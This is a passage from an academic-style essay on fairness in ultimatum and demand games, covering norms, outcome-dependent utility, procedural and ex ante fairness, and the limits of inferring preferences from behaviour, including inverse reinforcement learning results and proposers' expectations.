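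A defender can also say that if enough pairs like Ann and Bob meet, a new convention will develop between the two communities. O'Connor's models suggest that it could, though it might favour one side permanently. But the first such pair has no common convention to follow. Ann can still hold out for 60, accept less, or decide at random whether to accept, as Dacyn and Yudkowsky suggest. Conventions can explain why she claims 60, but her response to Bob's conflicting claim has to come from her own values or decision procedure.

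### Whether following a norm is a preference

The convention view works best in the demand game, where someone who wants only money has a good reason to demand 50 if she expects her partner to demand 50 too. It explains refusals in the ultimatum game less well. If everyone expects an offer of 50 and Bob offers 10, Ann still gets more money by accepting than by refusing, so she needs some reason beyond those expectations to refuse.

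Skyrms (2017), in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, treats norms as conventions backed by sanctions, and a refusal is a sanction against Bob. But imposing it costs Ann 10. Bicchieri supplies a motive by giving people a conditional preference for following norms. In her definition, a rule is a social norm if enough people know that it exists and applies, and would prefer to follow it provided that

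1. they believe enough others follow it, and
2. they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps may punish them if they don't.

A norm can therefore exist without anyone following it, if the right expectations are missing. In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts an offer x has the utility

x − k·max(N − x, 0),

where N is the share that the norm prescribes and k measures how much the norm matters to her. She accepts if x is more than kN/(1 + k). With N at 50, this is 25 when k is 1 and 40 when k is 4. With N at 60, it is the same formula as the one for Ann's 60% share in the section on utility functions.

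Although this seems to return fairness to the utility function, Bicchieri can answer that only k belongs there, and k contains no view about who should get what. The number N comes from the norm and changes with the situation. When experimenters called the proposer a "seller" and the responder a "buyer", proposers offered less and responders readily accepted, although the money was the same. Bicchieri's explanation is that people think a seller may fairly earn more. With Fehr and Schmidt's utilities, the responders' dislike of inequality would have to change with the labels.

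Bicchieri also proposes a case in which the two theories predict different choices. Someone must choose between 6 for herself and 1 for a stranger, or 5 for each, knowing that the stranger is unaware of the choice. Bicchieri predicts that a large majority will take the 6 "with a clear conscience", because nobody expects anything of them. A person who simply dislikes inequality has the same reason to choose 5 each whether or not the stranger knows. If some people still choose 5 each, their fairness does not depend on others' expectations, and the convention view cannot explain it.

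A survey of 126 people that Bicchieri conducted with Jason Dana gives some support to her emphasis on expectations. Respondents imagined a person dividing $10 with a stranger who had no say, and said which divisions they would cancel as an outsider with nothing to gain or lose. Their opinion of which division was most common helped predict whether they would cancel any, while their opinion of which was fairest did not. But the choices were hypothetical, and the best predictor was itself a judgement about fairness, namely whether they considered any division greedy. More than half of the respondents also said that no division would be unfair, even one in which the first person kept all $10.

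## What it costs to put all of fairness into the utility function

A utility function can represent any concern for fairness if theorists can describe outcomes in as much detail as they like, but each added detail makes it harder to predict what a person will do in the next game. Someone who wants to keep all of fairness in the utility function can answer Bicchieri's example of buyers and sellers in this way. They can say that getting 30 units as a buyer and getting 30 units as a responder are different outcomes, and that a person may rank them differently.

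### One offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders care about what else the proposer could have offered. The proposer divided 10 units and could always keep 8 and offer 2. The experimenters varied the other option. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, report how often responders refused the 8/2 offer in three of the versions:

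| Proposer's other option | Responders who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44.4% |
| None | 18% |
| Keep 10, offer 0 | 8.9% |

In another version, the proposer's alternative to 8/2 was to keep 2 and offer 8. Responders refused 8/2 significantly less often in that version than when the alternative was an even split.

In every version the responder chose between the same two results. If she accepted, the proposer got 8 and she got 2, and if she refused, both got nothing. Any utility function over final payoffs ranks these results the same way whatever the proposer's other option was, so each responder should have given the same answer every time. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help much. If people make more mistakes when two results are close in utility, they should make equally many in every version, because the two results are always equally close. Falk and colleagues conclude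 that economists should not define the utility of an action by its consequences alone, without regard to the alternatives.

Even when the proposer had no other option, and so could not be blamed for the offer, 18% of responders refused it. Nicklisch and Wolff take this as evidence that some people dislike the inequality itself. Refusals halved again when the alternative was 10/0, so responders seem to have given the proposer some credit for not taking everything.

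A questionnaire study supports this reading. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 people in Zurich to imagine someone dividing 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate each division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). The average rating for being given 2 francs depended heavily on what else the divider could have given:

| What the divider could have given | Average rating for giving 2 |
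|---|---|
| Any whole number from 0 to 10 | −71.9 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | −70.6 |
| 2 or 8 | −47.7 |
| Only 2 | −31.5 |
| 2 or less | −9.1 |

Giving 2 seemed less unkind when the only more generous choice was to give 8. Falk and Fischbacher suggest that people don't think it reasonable to demand that the divider keep less than she gives.

They then build a utility function from these answers. The kindness of an offer is what it gives the responder minus what it leaves the proposer, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the proposer intended the result. For the 8/2 offer, the difference is −6. If an even split was available, the multiplier is 1 and the kindness is −6. If the proposer had nothing better to offer, and this responder's multiplier for such cases is 0.3, the kindness is −1.8. Her utility is her money plus a term that rises when she hurts people who were unkind to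 her or helps people who were kind.

### Beliefs inside the utility function

Falk and Fischbacher developed an idea from Matthew Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). Rabin used psychological game theory, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti had introduced in 1989. It extends ordinary game theory by letting a player's utility depend on what the players believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs, as well as on how the game ends. For example, Ann may mind a low offer from Bob more if she thinks he expected her to accept it.

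Dean gives a simplified form of Rabin's utility function:

utility = own money + (other's kindness to me) × (my kindness to the other).

If the other player has been unkind, the first kindness term is negative, so being unkind in return raises my utility. To measure Bob's kindness to Ann, Rabin takes the highest and lowest amounts Bob could give her, excluding wasteful outcomes, and treats the midpoint as fair. Bob's kindness is the amount he gives her minus the midpoint, divided by the full range of amounts he could give her, including wasteful outcomes.

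Suppose Bob is dividing $1, can offer any amount, and thinks Ann will accept anything from 20 cents up. The midpoint between 0.20 and 1 is 0.60. If he offers her 20 cents, his kindness is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.4. Accepting counts as neither kind nor unkind, because it is the only response that doesn't waste money. Refusing costs him everything he could have had, so it has a kindness of −1. Ann's utilities are therefore

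- accept: 0.20 + (−0.4) × 0 = 0.20;
- refuse: 0 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 0.40.

The responder refuses, so Bob's belief about her was wrong and can't be part of an equilibrium. But if 20 cents was the most Bob could offer, his kindness is never negative, so she gets no satisfaction from refusing and accepts. The model can therefore explain why a responder refuses an offer in one game and accepts the same offer in another.

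The example also shows a weakness in the model: the kindness terms have no units but money does, so a theorist has to choose a unit of money before the model predicts anything. If we count the same money in cents, accepting is worth 20 and refusing is still worth 0.4, so Ann accepts. Kindness also stops mattering when the stakes are high enough.

Rabin's model also brings back the problem of several equilibria, even in games that had only one. Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, with each unit worth 40 cents. Two doves get $0.80 each, two hawks get $0.40 each, and a hawk who meets a dove gets $1.20 and leaves the dove nothing. By Rabin's measure, playing dove has a kindness of 1/2 and playing hawk has a kindness of −1/2, whatever the other player does. Ann's utilities are:

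| | Ann plays dove | Ann plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| She expects dove, and thinks Bob expects dove | 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 | 1.20 − 0.25 = 0.95 |
| She expects hawk, and thinks Bob expects hawk | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 |

Mutual kindness and mutual unkindness are both equilibria, because Ann and Bob each treat the other as they expect to be treated. Adding fairness to the utilities has turned a game with one equilibrium into one with two, and Ann and Bob need something else to settle which one they play.

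This makes it harder to pass the test of independence. In ordinary theory, we can change what Ann believes without changing how much she values any outcome. Here, the value she puts on Bob's money depends on what she thinks he will do and what she thinks he expects from her. In equilibrium those beliefs must be correct, so they depend on how both players choose. If Ann and Bob switched to a different decision procedure, they might behave differently, and Ann would then want different things for Bob. A defender can say that her utility function hasn't changed, because the formula would stay the same, but the utilities it assigns now depend on what the decision procedures produce.

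### When may two outcomes count as different?

Rabin puts beliefs into the utility function. Another approach is to include the alternatives in the description of the outcome. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) argues that a person's ranking can reasonably depend on the menu, the set of options she has. In one of his standard examples, a polite guest takes an apple if the bowl contains two, but nothing if it contains only one. If the outcomes are described only as "apple" and "nothing", her preferences seem to reverse for no reason. Sen also thinks it can matter who does the choosing. You might be delighted if your host put you in the most comfortable chair at a garden party, but you would not rush to take it yourself.

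We can make the guest consistent by saying that she likes apples and dislikes taking the last one. In the same way, "2 units from someone who could have offered 5" and "2 units from someone whose only other option was to offer less" can be separate outcomes for the responder. The responder can then refuse the 2 units in the first case and accept them in the second while maximising a single utility function.

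This method can also excuse preferences that the theory was supposed to rule out. John Broome discusses an example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. With four outcomes instead of three, the circle disappears. If anyone can always reply this way, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choice.

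Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different, roughly, only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's reply succeeds if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer something. A responder can treat 2 units from a proposer who could have split evenly as a different outcome from 2 units from one who couldn't, if she has good reason to mind unfair treatment. She can't treat the same offer on Tuesday and on Wednesday as different outcomes unless the day gives her a reason to prefer one.

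The restriction keeps the theory from being empty, but it requires a judgement about which reasons are good before anyone can write down a utility function. In the joint project, Ann and Bob disagree about this judgement. On Broome's rule, a 60/40 split after Ann has done most of the work is a different outcome from a 60/40 split after equal work if effort is a good reason to prefer a larger share for the person who worked more. Someone who thinks effort is irrelevant will list one outcome where Ann lists two. The decision procedure can still be neutral about who should get what, but only because the theorist has already taken a side in listing the outcomes.

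Economists who just want to predict behaviour may prefer an empirical rule that treats two outcomes as different if people respond to the difference, with or without a good reason. People can respond to very small differences. *The relevance of equal splits* reports on an ultimatum game in which the experimenters replaced the exactly equal split with a nearly equal one, slightly favouring the proposer in one version and the responder in the other. Proposers then made fair offers less often. Exact equality therefore seems to have a special value, either for the proposers or for the responders whose refusals they fear. A theorist can add this value to the utility function too, but would probably not have thought to do so before seeing the result.

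### Preferences over procedures

People may also care about how a decision comes about, even if they expect the same result either way. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, designed an experiment to separate this concern from all concern with results. A proposer chose between 100 units each and a division that gave 20 to himself and 180 to the responder. The participants considered three procedures:

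- In the dictator game, the responder could say that she agreed or disagreed, but it made no difference.
- In the yes-no game, she accepted or refused without knowing what the proposer had chosen, and a refusal left both with nothing.
- In the ultimatum game, she knew the proposal before she accepted or refused.

Neither proposal gives the responder less than half, so a responder who cares about money or equality has little reason to refuse, and all three games should end the same way. To check this, the experimenters also asked participants what they would do in each game and what they expected their opponent to do. Even people whose answers implied the same result under both procedures were willing to pay to have one rather than the other. Most often, they preferred a yes-no game or a dictator game to a coin toss between that game and the ultimatum game.

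The participants also took a test of moral reasoning. Those who appealed to equal rights more often were more likely to prefer the yes-no game or the ultimatum game to a coin toss between the two. In the yes-no game the players have equal rights to decide, while in the ultimatum game both players know everything that has happened so far when they act. But some of the preferences may have little to do with fairness, because they were also linked to how simple or efficient people found each procedure. The conclusion also depends on people reporting their expectations accurately. Someone who says she is sure what her opponent will do, but slightly doubts it, may have an ordinary reason to prefer one of the games.

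*Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor 2009) found that many people will give up control. Proposers with $10 to divide first decided whether the other player could reject their offer. A proposer who cares only about money should keep full control, and so should one who cares only about the final division, since he can then impose whatever division he thinks best. Yet 33 of 54 online proposers and 26 of 52 student proposers gave the other player the power to refuse. Even those who kept full control gave away more than people the experimenter had made dictators, who gave less than $3 on average. In another version, the proposer could quietly keep the $10, in which case Shor never recruited a second player. Many still chose to play the ultimatum game, so they weren't just afraid of looking selfish to the other player.

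We can put all this into a utility function by counting the procedure as part of the outcome. "Five dollars each, and you had a say" can then have a higher utility than "five dollars each, because I decided". This fits Weibull's proposal to define preferences over whole plays of the game. But no play of the yes-no game is also a play of the ultimatum game, so we can't infer anything about one game from a person's ranking of plays in the other unless we assume that features such as having a say are worth the same in both.

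### Fair chances

Randomness creates a more serious problem, because here the utility function conflicts with one of the assumptions it depends on. Peter Diamond (1967) imagined a choice between two policies for a society of two people. One policy gives a benefit to the first person for certain, and the other gives each person an even chance of it. The two possible outcomes are equally good, since each leaves one person with the benefit and one without. Diamond still thought the second policy was better, because it gives the second person a fair chance.

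Mark Machina (1989) turned this into a story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates the independence axiom, Nash's assumption that swapping equally good prospects inside a lottery leaves the lottery equally good. The coin toss is a lottery between "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it". If we swap "Benjamin gets it" for "Abigail gets it", Abigail gets the treat either way. Under the axiom, the mother should like this as much as the toss, but she likes it less. The toss's expected utility is half of u(Abigail) plus half of u(Benjamin), which can't be greater than both u(Abigail) and u(Benjamin).

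Machina adds a second difficulty. Suppose the mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she consulted her original preferences again, she would have to agree, and the loser of the next toss could make the same request. She would naturally answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

We can make sense of that answer by redescribing the outcomes. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can be better than "Abigail gets the treat because Mum picked her", since only the second is unfair to Benjamin. If the fair results are worth 1 each and the unfair results 0.8 each, the toss is worth 1 and there is no violation. Once the coin has landed, giving Abigail the treat is also worth 1, so the mother has no reason to toss again. But this makes her utilities harder to measure. The method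 in the first section relies on people comparing sure things with lotteries over the same outcomes. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can't be a sure thing, because it requires a toss that Benjamin might have won.

Another way is to leave the outcomes as they are and change the procedure. The mother chooses a policy, "toss the coin once and follow the result", and sticks to it. She behaves the same way under both descriptions. We have to place fairness either in how she values the results or in how she chooses.

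Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that the same difficulty affects bargainers, who have a stake of their own. In one of their examples, I like 8 for me and 5 for you at least as much as 7 each. Now suppose we toss a coin, and heads gives me 1,000 and you nothing. I might then prefer 7 each on tails, to make up for your bad deal on heads. This seems reasonable, but the independence axiom forbids it, since heads has the same result whichever division I choose for tails. Fudenberg and Levine call this concern "ex ante fairness", meaning fairness in people's chances before the outcome is known. They point out that five leading models of social preferences, including Fehr and Schmidt's and Bolton and Ockenfels's, leave it out when theorists extend them to lotteries by ordinary expected utility.

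Theorists could instead apply the same formulas to each person's average payoff. Suppose Ann has Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, with α = 1 and β = 0.6, and the prize is 1 unit. The two methods give:

| Prospect | Average of Ann's utilities | Utility of the average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, both win; tails, neither does | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, Ann wins; tails, Bob wins | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ann wins for certain | 0.4 | 0.4 |

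Under ordinary expected utility, Ann would rather take the prize for certain than toss a coin with Bob for it, because she places no value on his having had a chance. If she looks at average payoffs instead, she prefers the toss, but she no longer cares about "ex post fairness", or equality after the draw. She is indifferent between winning or losing together with Bob and having one of them win while the other loses. Combining the two columns lets her care about both Bob's chance and equality after the draw. With a weight of 0.1 on the left column and 0.9 on the right, the three prospects are worth 0.5, 0.42 and 0.4. But Ann now prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which violates independence.

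Fudenberg and Levine also prove that a concern for equality after the draw affects how people evaluate risks to their own money. Suppose Ann prefers to win or lose together with Bob, and her preferences over her own lotteries don't depend on which side of the coin pays him. When Bob wins on heads, she prefers to win on heads too. If Bob wins on tails instead, her ranking of her own lotteries shouldn't change, so she must still prefer to win on heads. But then she and Bob would never win together, which contradicts her preference for sharing his luck.

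Her attitude to her own risks must therefore depend on what happens to Bob. If we ask her, as in the first section, what certain sum is as good as a coin toss between 0 and 100, her answer may depend on whether Bob wins when she does. So we can't first measure how much she values her own money and then add fairness as an extra term.

### Refusing at random

These results bear on the responder who accepts a low offer only some of the time. Ann thinks that she should get 60, Bob offers her 40, and she accepts with a probability of 2/3, which keeps his average at the 40 she thinks he deserves. If she is an expected utility maximiser choosing after the offer has arrived, the random response is worth

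(2/3) × u(accept) + (1/3) × u(refuse).

The expected utility of randomising between accepting and refusing is a weighted average of u(accept) and u(refuse), so it is never more than the larger of the two. A responder can be indifferent between accepting, refusing and randomising, but if she strictly prefers to randomise, she violates the independence axiom. Adding envy or a sense of duty to u(accept) and u(refuse) can't change this, because the expected utility of randomising is still a weighted average of the two.

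If we give up the axiom, it isn't hard to find preferences that fit. Suppose Ann cares about her average payoff but loses k for every unit by which Bob's average is above 40. Accepting with probability p is then worth

V(p) = 40p − k·max(60p − 40, 0).

With k = 1, refusing for certain is worth 0, accepting for certain is worth 20, and accepting with probability 2/3 is worth about 26.7. For any k above 2/3, the best probability is 2/3. The adapted Fehr and Schmidt function could not make 2/3 the unique best probability.

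Ann now has the mother's problem. Suppose she rolls a die, intending to accept on 1 to 4 and refuse on 5 or 6. If she consults V again after the roll, another roll is worth 26.7, while accepting is worth 20 and refusing is worth 0. So she rolls again whatever the result, and never gives Bob an answer. To stop, she has to either commit to the first roll or remember that Bob has already faced his one-in-three chance of losing the deal.

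We can again restore expected utility by treating "refused after a fair roll" as a different outcome from "refused outright". But then we have to decide how much better the first is, and we could just as easily choose numbers that make her favour a probability of 1/2 or 9/10. The probability of 2/3 comes from Dacyn's and Yudkowsky's reasoning about what Bob stands to gain, and the redescribed utilities only record it.

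It is simpler to explain Ann's dice as a policy that she chooses before Bob makes his offer. Suppose she wants only money, and 30% of the people in Bob's position sincerely think she should get 40 and will never offer more. The rest want only money, can predict her policy, and will offer her 60 unless a 40 offer pays them better on average. Her policies for an offer of 40 earn her:

| Policy when offered 40 | Ann's average |
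|---|---|
| Always accept | 40 |
| Always refuse | 0.7 × 60 = 42 |
| Accept with probability 2/3 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 26.7 = 50 |

(Proposers are assumed to offer 60 when the two offers pay them equally.) Randomising is strictly the best of the three, and Ann's preferences satisfy independence. Her random policy affects which offer she gets, so it is more than a lottery between accepting and refusing a fixed offer. A plain utility function for money is therefore enough for a tactical bargainer who chooses by policy. An agent who chooses act by act and strictly prefers to randomise for the sake of fairness needs either redescribed outcomes or preferences that violate independence.

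### What remains of the utility function

The drawback of defining outcomes more finely is easiest to see in the 8/2 experiment. If utilities depend only on final payoffs, we can predict from one refusal what the responder will do in all four versions. That prediction is strong but false. If each version has its own outcomes, we have to learn her response to each one separately, and those four responses don't help us predict her response in a fifth version. Falk and Fischbacher's model is a compromise that describes each person by a few numbers that stay the same in every game. These numbers measure how much she cares about repaying kindness and how far she excuses an unkind result that the proposer could not have improved.

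Models like theirs can still be too flexible. Nicklisch and Wolff quote the economist Joel Sobel's complaint that the models' success with experimental results is "a tribute to their flexibility rather than actual support for the formulation". To test the models more strictly, they changed what happens after a refusal. A proposer offered a share of €12. A responder who refused kept a fixed fraction of the offer and could then set the proposer's payoff at any level the remaining money allowed, at no further cost to herself. Suppose the offer was €4 and she could keep half of it. If she dislikes inequality, she should leave the proposer €2, the same amount she keeps. If she wants to repay unkindness, most reciprocity models imply that she should leave him nothing, however slight the unkindness, because punishing him more costs her nothing.

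In an experiment with 153 pairs of players, models of inequality aversion accounted for 16–17% of the observations and traditional models of reciprocity for 18–38%. A substantial group of responders fit neither kind of model. They left more to proposers who had offered more, but did not make the payoffs equal. When refusing cost three-quarters of the offer instead of half, about a fifth of the responders seemed to switch from this graduated punishment to harsh punishment. A theorist could write a new utility function for them, but would also have to explain why a higher price for refusing changed how they punished.

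Once we have fixed the list of outcomes, transitivity and independence still rule out many patterns of choice, so we can tell when a bargainer's choices are inconsistent. Utilities also let us compare motives that otherwise have nothing in common. If a responder will take 3 units out of 10 from a machine but demands 4 from a person who could have offered 5, we can say that the insult matters to her about as much as one unit of money. The participants who paid for a procedure in the experiment by Chlaß and colleagues put a price on it in the same way. If we instead gave the responder separate rules about insults and money, we would need a third rule for when they conflict, and it would have to weigh them against each other much as a utility function does. But Fudenberg and Levine's results mean that we can't always measure these values separately. For example, we can't find out what a risk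 to Ann's own money is worth to her without knowing what Bob stands to win or lose on the same toss.

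## Whether choices can show where the line falls

When people pay to have one procedure rather than another, the price shows what the procedure is worth to them only if they choose what they rank highest. Someone who follows a policy might pay for a different reason. An observer who sees only people's choices therefore has to work out both what they want and how they choose.

Suppose Ann is the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 units. She accepts any offer of 45 or more and refuses anything less, so when Bob offers her 40 she refuses. At least three kinds of agent would behave this way:

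1. A money-maximiser following a policy. She wants only money, and she chose a threshold of 45 because she thinks enough proposers will predict it and meet it.
2. A fairness-lover choosing the best act. She has Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality with an α of 4, which makes 45 the lowest whole offer she will take.
3. A fixed rule with no values. A short program compares the offer with 45 and prints "accept" or "refuse".

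Bob could try every offer from 0 to 100 without finding a difference between the responders. He could not work out the fairness-lover's exact α either, because when offers are in whole units, any value from just above 3.7 up to 4.5 gives the same threshold.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner includes the agent's biases and false beliefs as well as its decision procedure.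 A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Even if an observer knows an agent's whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into that policy. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Ann's refusals are therefore compatible with wanting money, wanting equality or wanting Bob to have everything.

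Other gaps in what behaviour reveals are less serious. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which choices are best. If an agent always chooses optimally, an observer can learn more by watching it in many environments. But if the agent may be irrational, this may not help, because its mistakes can differ between environments. For example, even if Ann also refuses low offers in secret, she may love money and just have a crude habit of refusing small shares.

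### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Some of these pairs are silly, and a sensible observer would normally prefer a simpler explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Ann |
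|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She follows a fixed rule and has no values |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | All she values is doing what she in fact does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks what she likes least |

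To see why these pairs are simple, start with the pair (p, R) that we believe is the right one. Running p on R produces π, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Writing K for complexity, we have

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one, so the degenerate pairs are never more than c away from the simplest explanation.

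Simplicity gives little reason to prefer a good theory of Ann to a fixed rule that produces the same responses. A single α predicts her responses in many games, while a table of all those responses would be very long. But the rule can be stated as "do whatever someone with an α of 4 would do", which is hardly longer than the theory it copies.

Simplicity also does not distinguish an agent's values from their opposites. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its description is only a few lines longer. For example, "Ann loves inequality and chooses as badly as she can" is about as simple as "Ann dislikes inequality and chooses well".

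The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a very short name. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict it to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that a full account of a person's planner has to state the size of every bias. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so behaviour alone does not determine which explanation is reasonable. If Mindermann and Armstrong are wrong about the complexity, the observer is only slightly better off, since the intended pair would then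 roughly tie with the degenerate ones.

### Assumptions and mechanisms

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For instance, if we assume that Ann understands when a refusal is secret and doesn't give up money for nothing, her secret refusals are good evidence that she cares about the division itself. An experimenter who compares people's behaviour in different games has to make similar assumptions.

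The theorem also leaves open what an observer could learn by looking inside the agent. The three versions of Ann would reach their refusals in different ways. The money-maximiser needs an estimate of what proposers will concede, so lowering that estimate would lower her threshold. It would not affect the fairness-lover, who works out how far behind Bob she would be, or the program that compares the offer with 45. Someone with access to the mechanism could therefore tell the three apart, although an agent that stores only the number 45 would still be ambiguous.

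Mindermann and Armstrong are concerned with AI systems meant to learn what people want. Suppose Ann has an assistant that bargains for her after watching her refuse low offers in public. If it assumes that she always picks the best act, it will conclude that she dislikes inequality, and it will refuse low offers in secret too. This wastes her money if she refuses in public only to get better offers. If the assistant instead assumes that she wants only money, it will accept low offers in secret, which is wrong if she does dislike inequality. Watching more of her public refusals would not correct either mistake.

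Mindermann and Armstrong show that the possible loss is large by applying a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret, and Ann's behaviour can't rule that function out. In practice, researchers often assume "noisy rationality", meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption helps if people's mistakes are random, but it leads an observer to mistake a repeated error for a preference.

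### Choosing which offers to make

Much recent work assumes a planner and asks what an observer can then learn. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They assume noisy rationality. For a responder who has only two options and values refusing at zero, their formula for the probability of accepting becomes

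1/(1 + e^(−u)),

where u is her utility from accepting. (Its scale is set so that the noise parameter in their formula is 1.)

Suppose Bob knows that Ann weighs her own money against how far she falls behind, but does not know the weights. For an offer of x below 50, her utility from accepting is wx − v(100 − 2x). Two possible pairs of weights give these chances of acceptance:

| Weight on money, w | Weight on being behind, v | Accepts 20 | Accepts 40 |
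|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 27% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 27% | 50% |

If Bob always offers 20, he will never learn which Ann he is facing, however many games they play, because her responses to a single offer give him one equation with two unknown weights. If he also offers 40 often enough, he can find both weights.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that this problem can affect a leader's own results. In some games, no single policy lets the leader learn enough about the follower to guarantee good play, however many responses the leader sees. They therefore give a method for choosing a series of informative policies. After K rounds, the leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and they show no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases. They test the method in simulations, including one where rangers must learn what poachers want.

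However, their follower responds only to the leader's current policy, whereas a tactical bargainer would also try to influence later ones. If Ann knows that Bob is offering 40 to see whether he can do so regularly, she has a good reason to refuse even if she wants only money. Using his method, Bob would attribute her refusal to a dislike of being behind.

Tactical motives can remain hidden even from an observer who knows how Ann plans ahead. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, we can add a bonus for reaching a situation and take it back later without changing what the agent does. For example, Ann might feel a burst of satisfaction when a refusal earns her a reputation for toughness, then slight discomfort in each later round from keeping it up. If the discounted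 discomfort exactly cancels the satisfaction, she behaves as she would with neither, so an observer can't tell whether she enjoyed refusing.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. In a model that leaves out Ann's reputation, her interest in tomorrow's offers would appear as a taste for refusing today's. Varying the environment can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, under certain conditions, a reward learned from sufficiently different environments will carry over to new ones even if it is not fully identified. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) has the more modest aim of finding the range of actions an agent might take in new circumstances, given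 that its behaviour leaves some uncertainty about how it represents the world, rather than recovering a single account of the agent.

### What a fair offer reveals

Economists face a similar problem with proposers, who may offer half out of fairness or for fear of refusal. Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, drew attention to this problem, and Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives a worked example. One kind of proposer wants to maximise his own money. Another wants to maximise the product of the two players' payoffs, which Manski describes as a strong form of fairness. Each may hold any of three beliefs about responders. With 100 units to divide, their best offers are:

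| Believed chance that a responder accepts an offer of c | Offer if he wants money | Offer if he wants the largest product |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 at c = 0 to 1 at c = 50 | 25 | 50 |
| c/(100 − c), reaching 1 at c = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| c/100 | 50 | about 67 |

The offer of 25, for example, comes from maximising (100 − c)(1/2 + c/100). Four of the six types offer exactly half, so an experimenter who sees an even split can't tell whether the proposer wants money or fairness. The proposer who offers 67 gives away more than half partly out of fear that the responder will refuse an even split.

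Researchers have usually dealt with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that proposers know how often responders really accept each offer. Manski finds this implausible in general, because people trying to form accurate expectations face the same difficulties as economists trying to measure them. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that an experimenter who wants to learn how common each type of player is would be assuming that the players already know. The paper's alternative method doesn't need this assumption. It can't generally determine how common each type is, but it narrows the range of possibilities.

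Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, show that weaker assumptions still make proposers' choices testable. They assume that a person prefers a division in which everyone gains and she gains at least as much as anyone else, and that proposers expect responders to have such preferences too. Proposers' choices must then satisfy a standard consistency condition from consumer theory, which rules out certain cycles in the preferences those choices reveal. In an experiment with ultimatum games that varied the total and the cost of giving, 69 of 83 proposers never violated the condition, and nine of the other 14 violated it by only a tiny amount. Most proposers' choices therefore fit some combination of preferences and beliefs. But the test can't separate a selfish proposer with cautious beliefs from a fair-minded one, because both can pass it.

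### Asking proposers what they expect

Manski recommends asking people for their expectations as probabilities. Bellemare and colleagues did this with 377 Dutch proposers who each had €10 to divide. They chose among eight divisions, none exactly even. The closest two gave the responder €4.50 or €5.50. After choosing, the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept, or would refuse, each offer.

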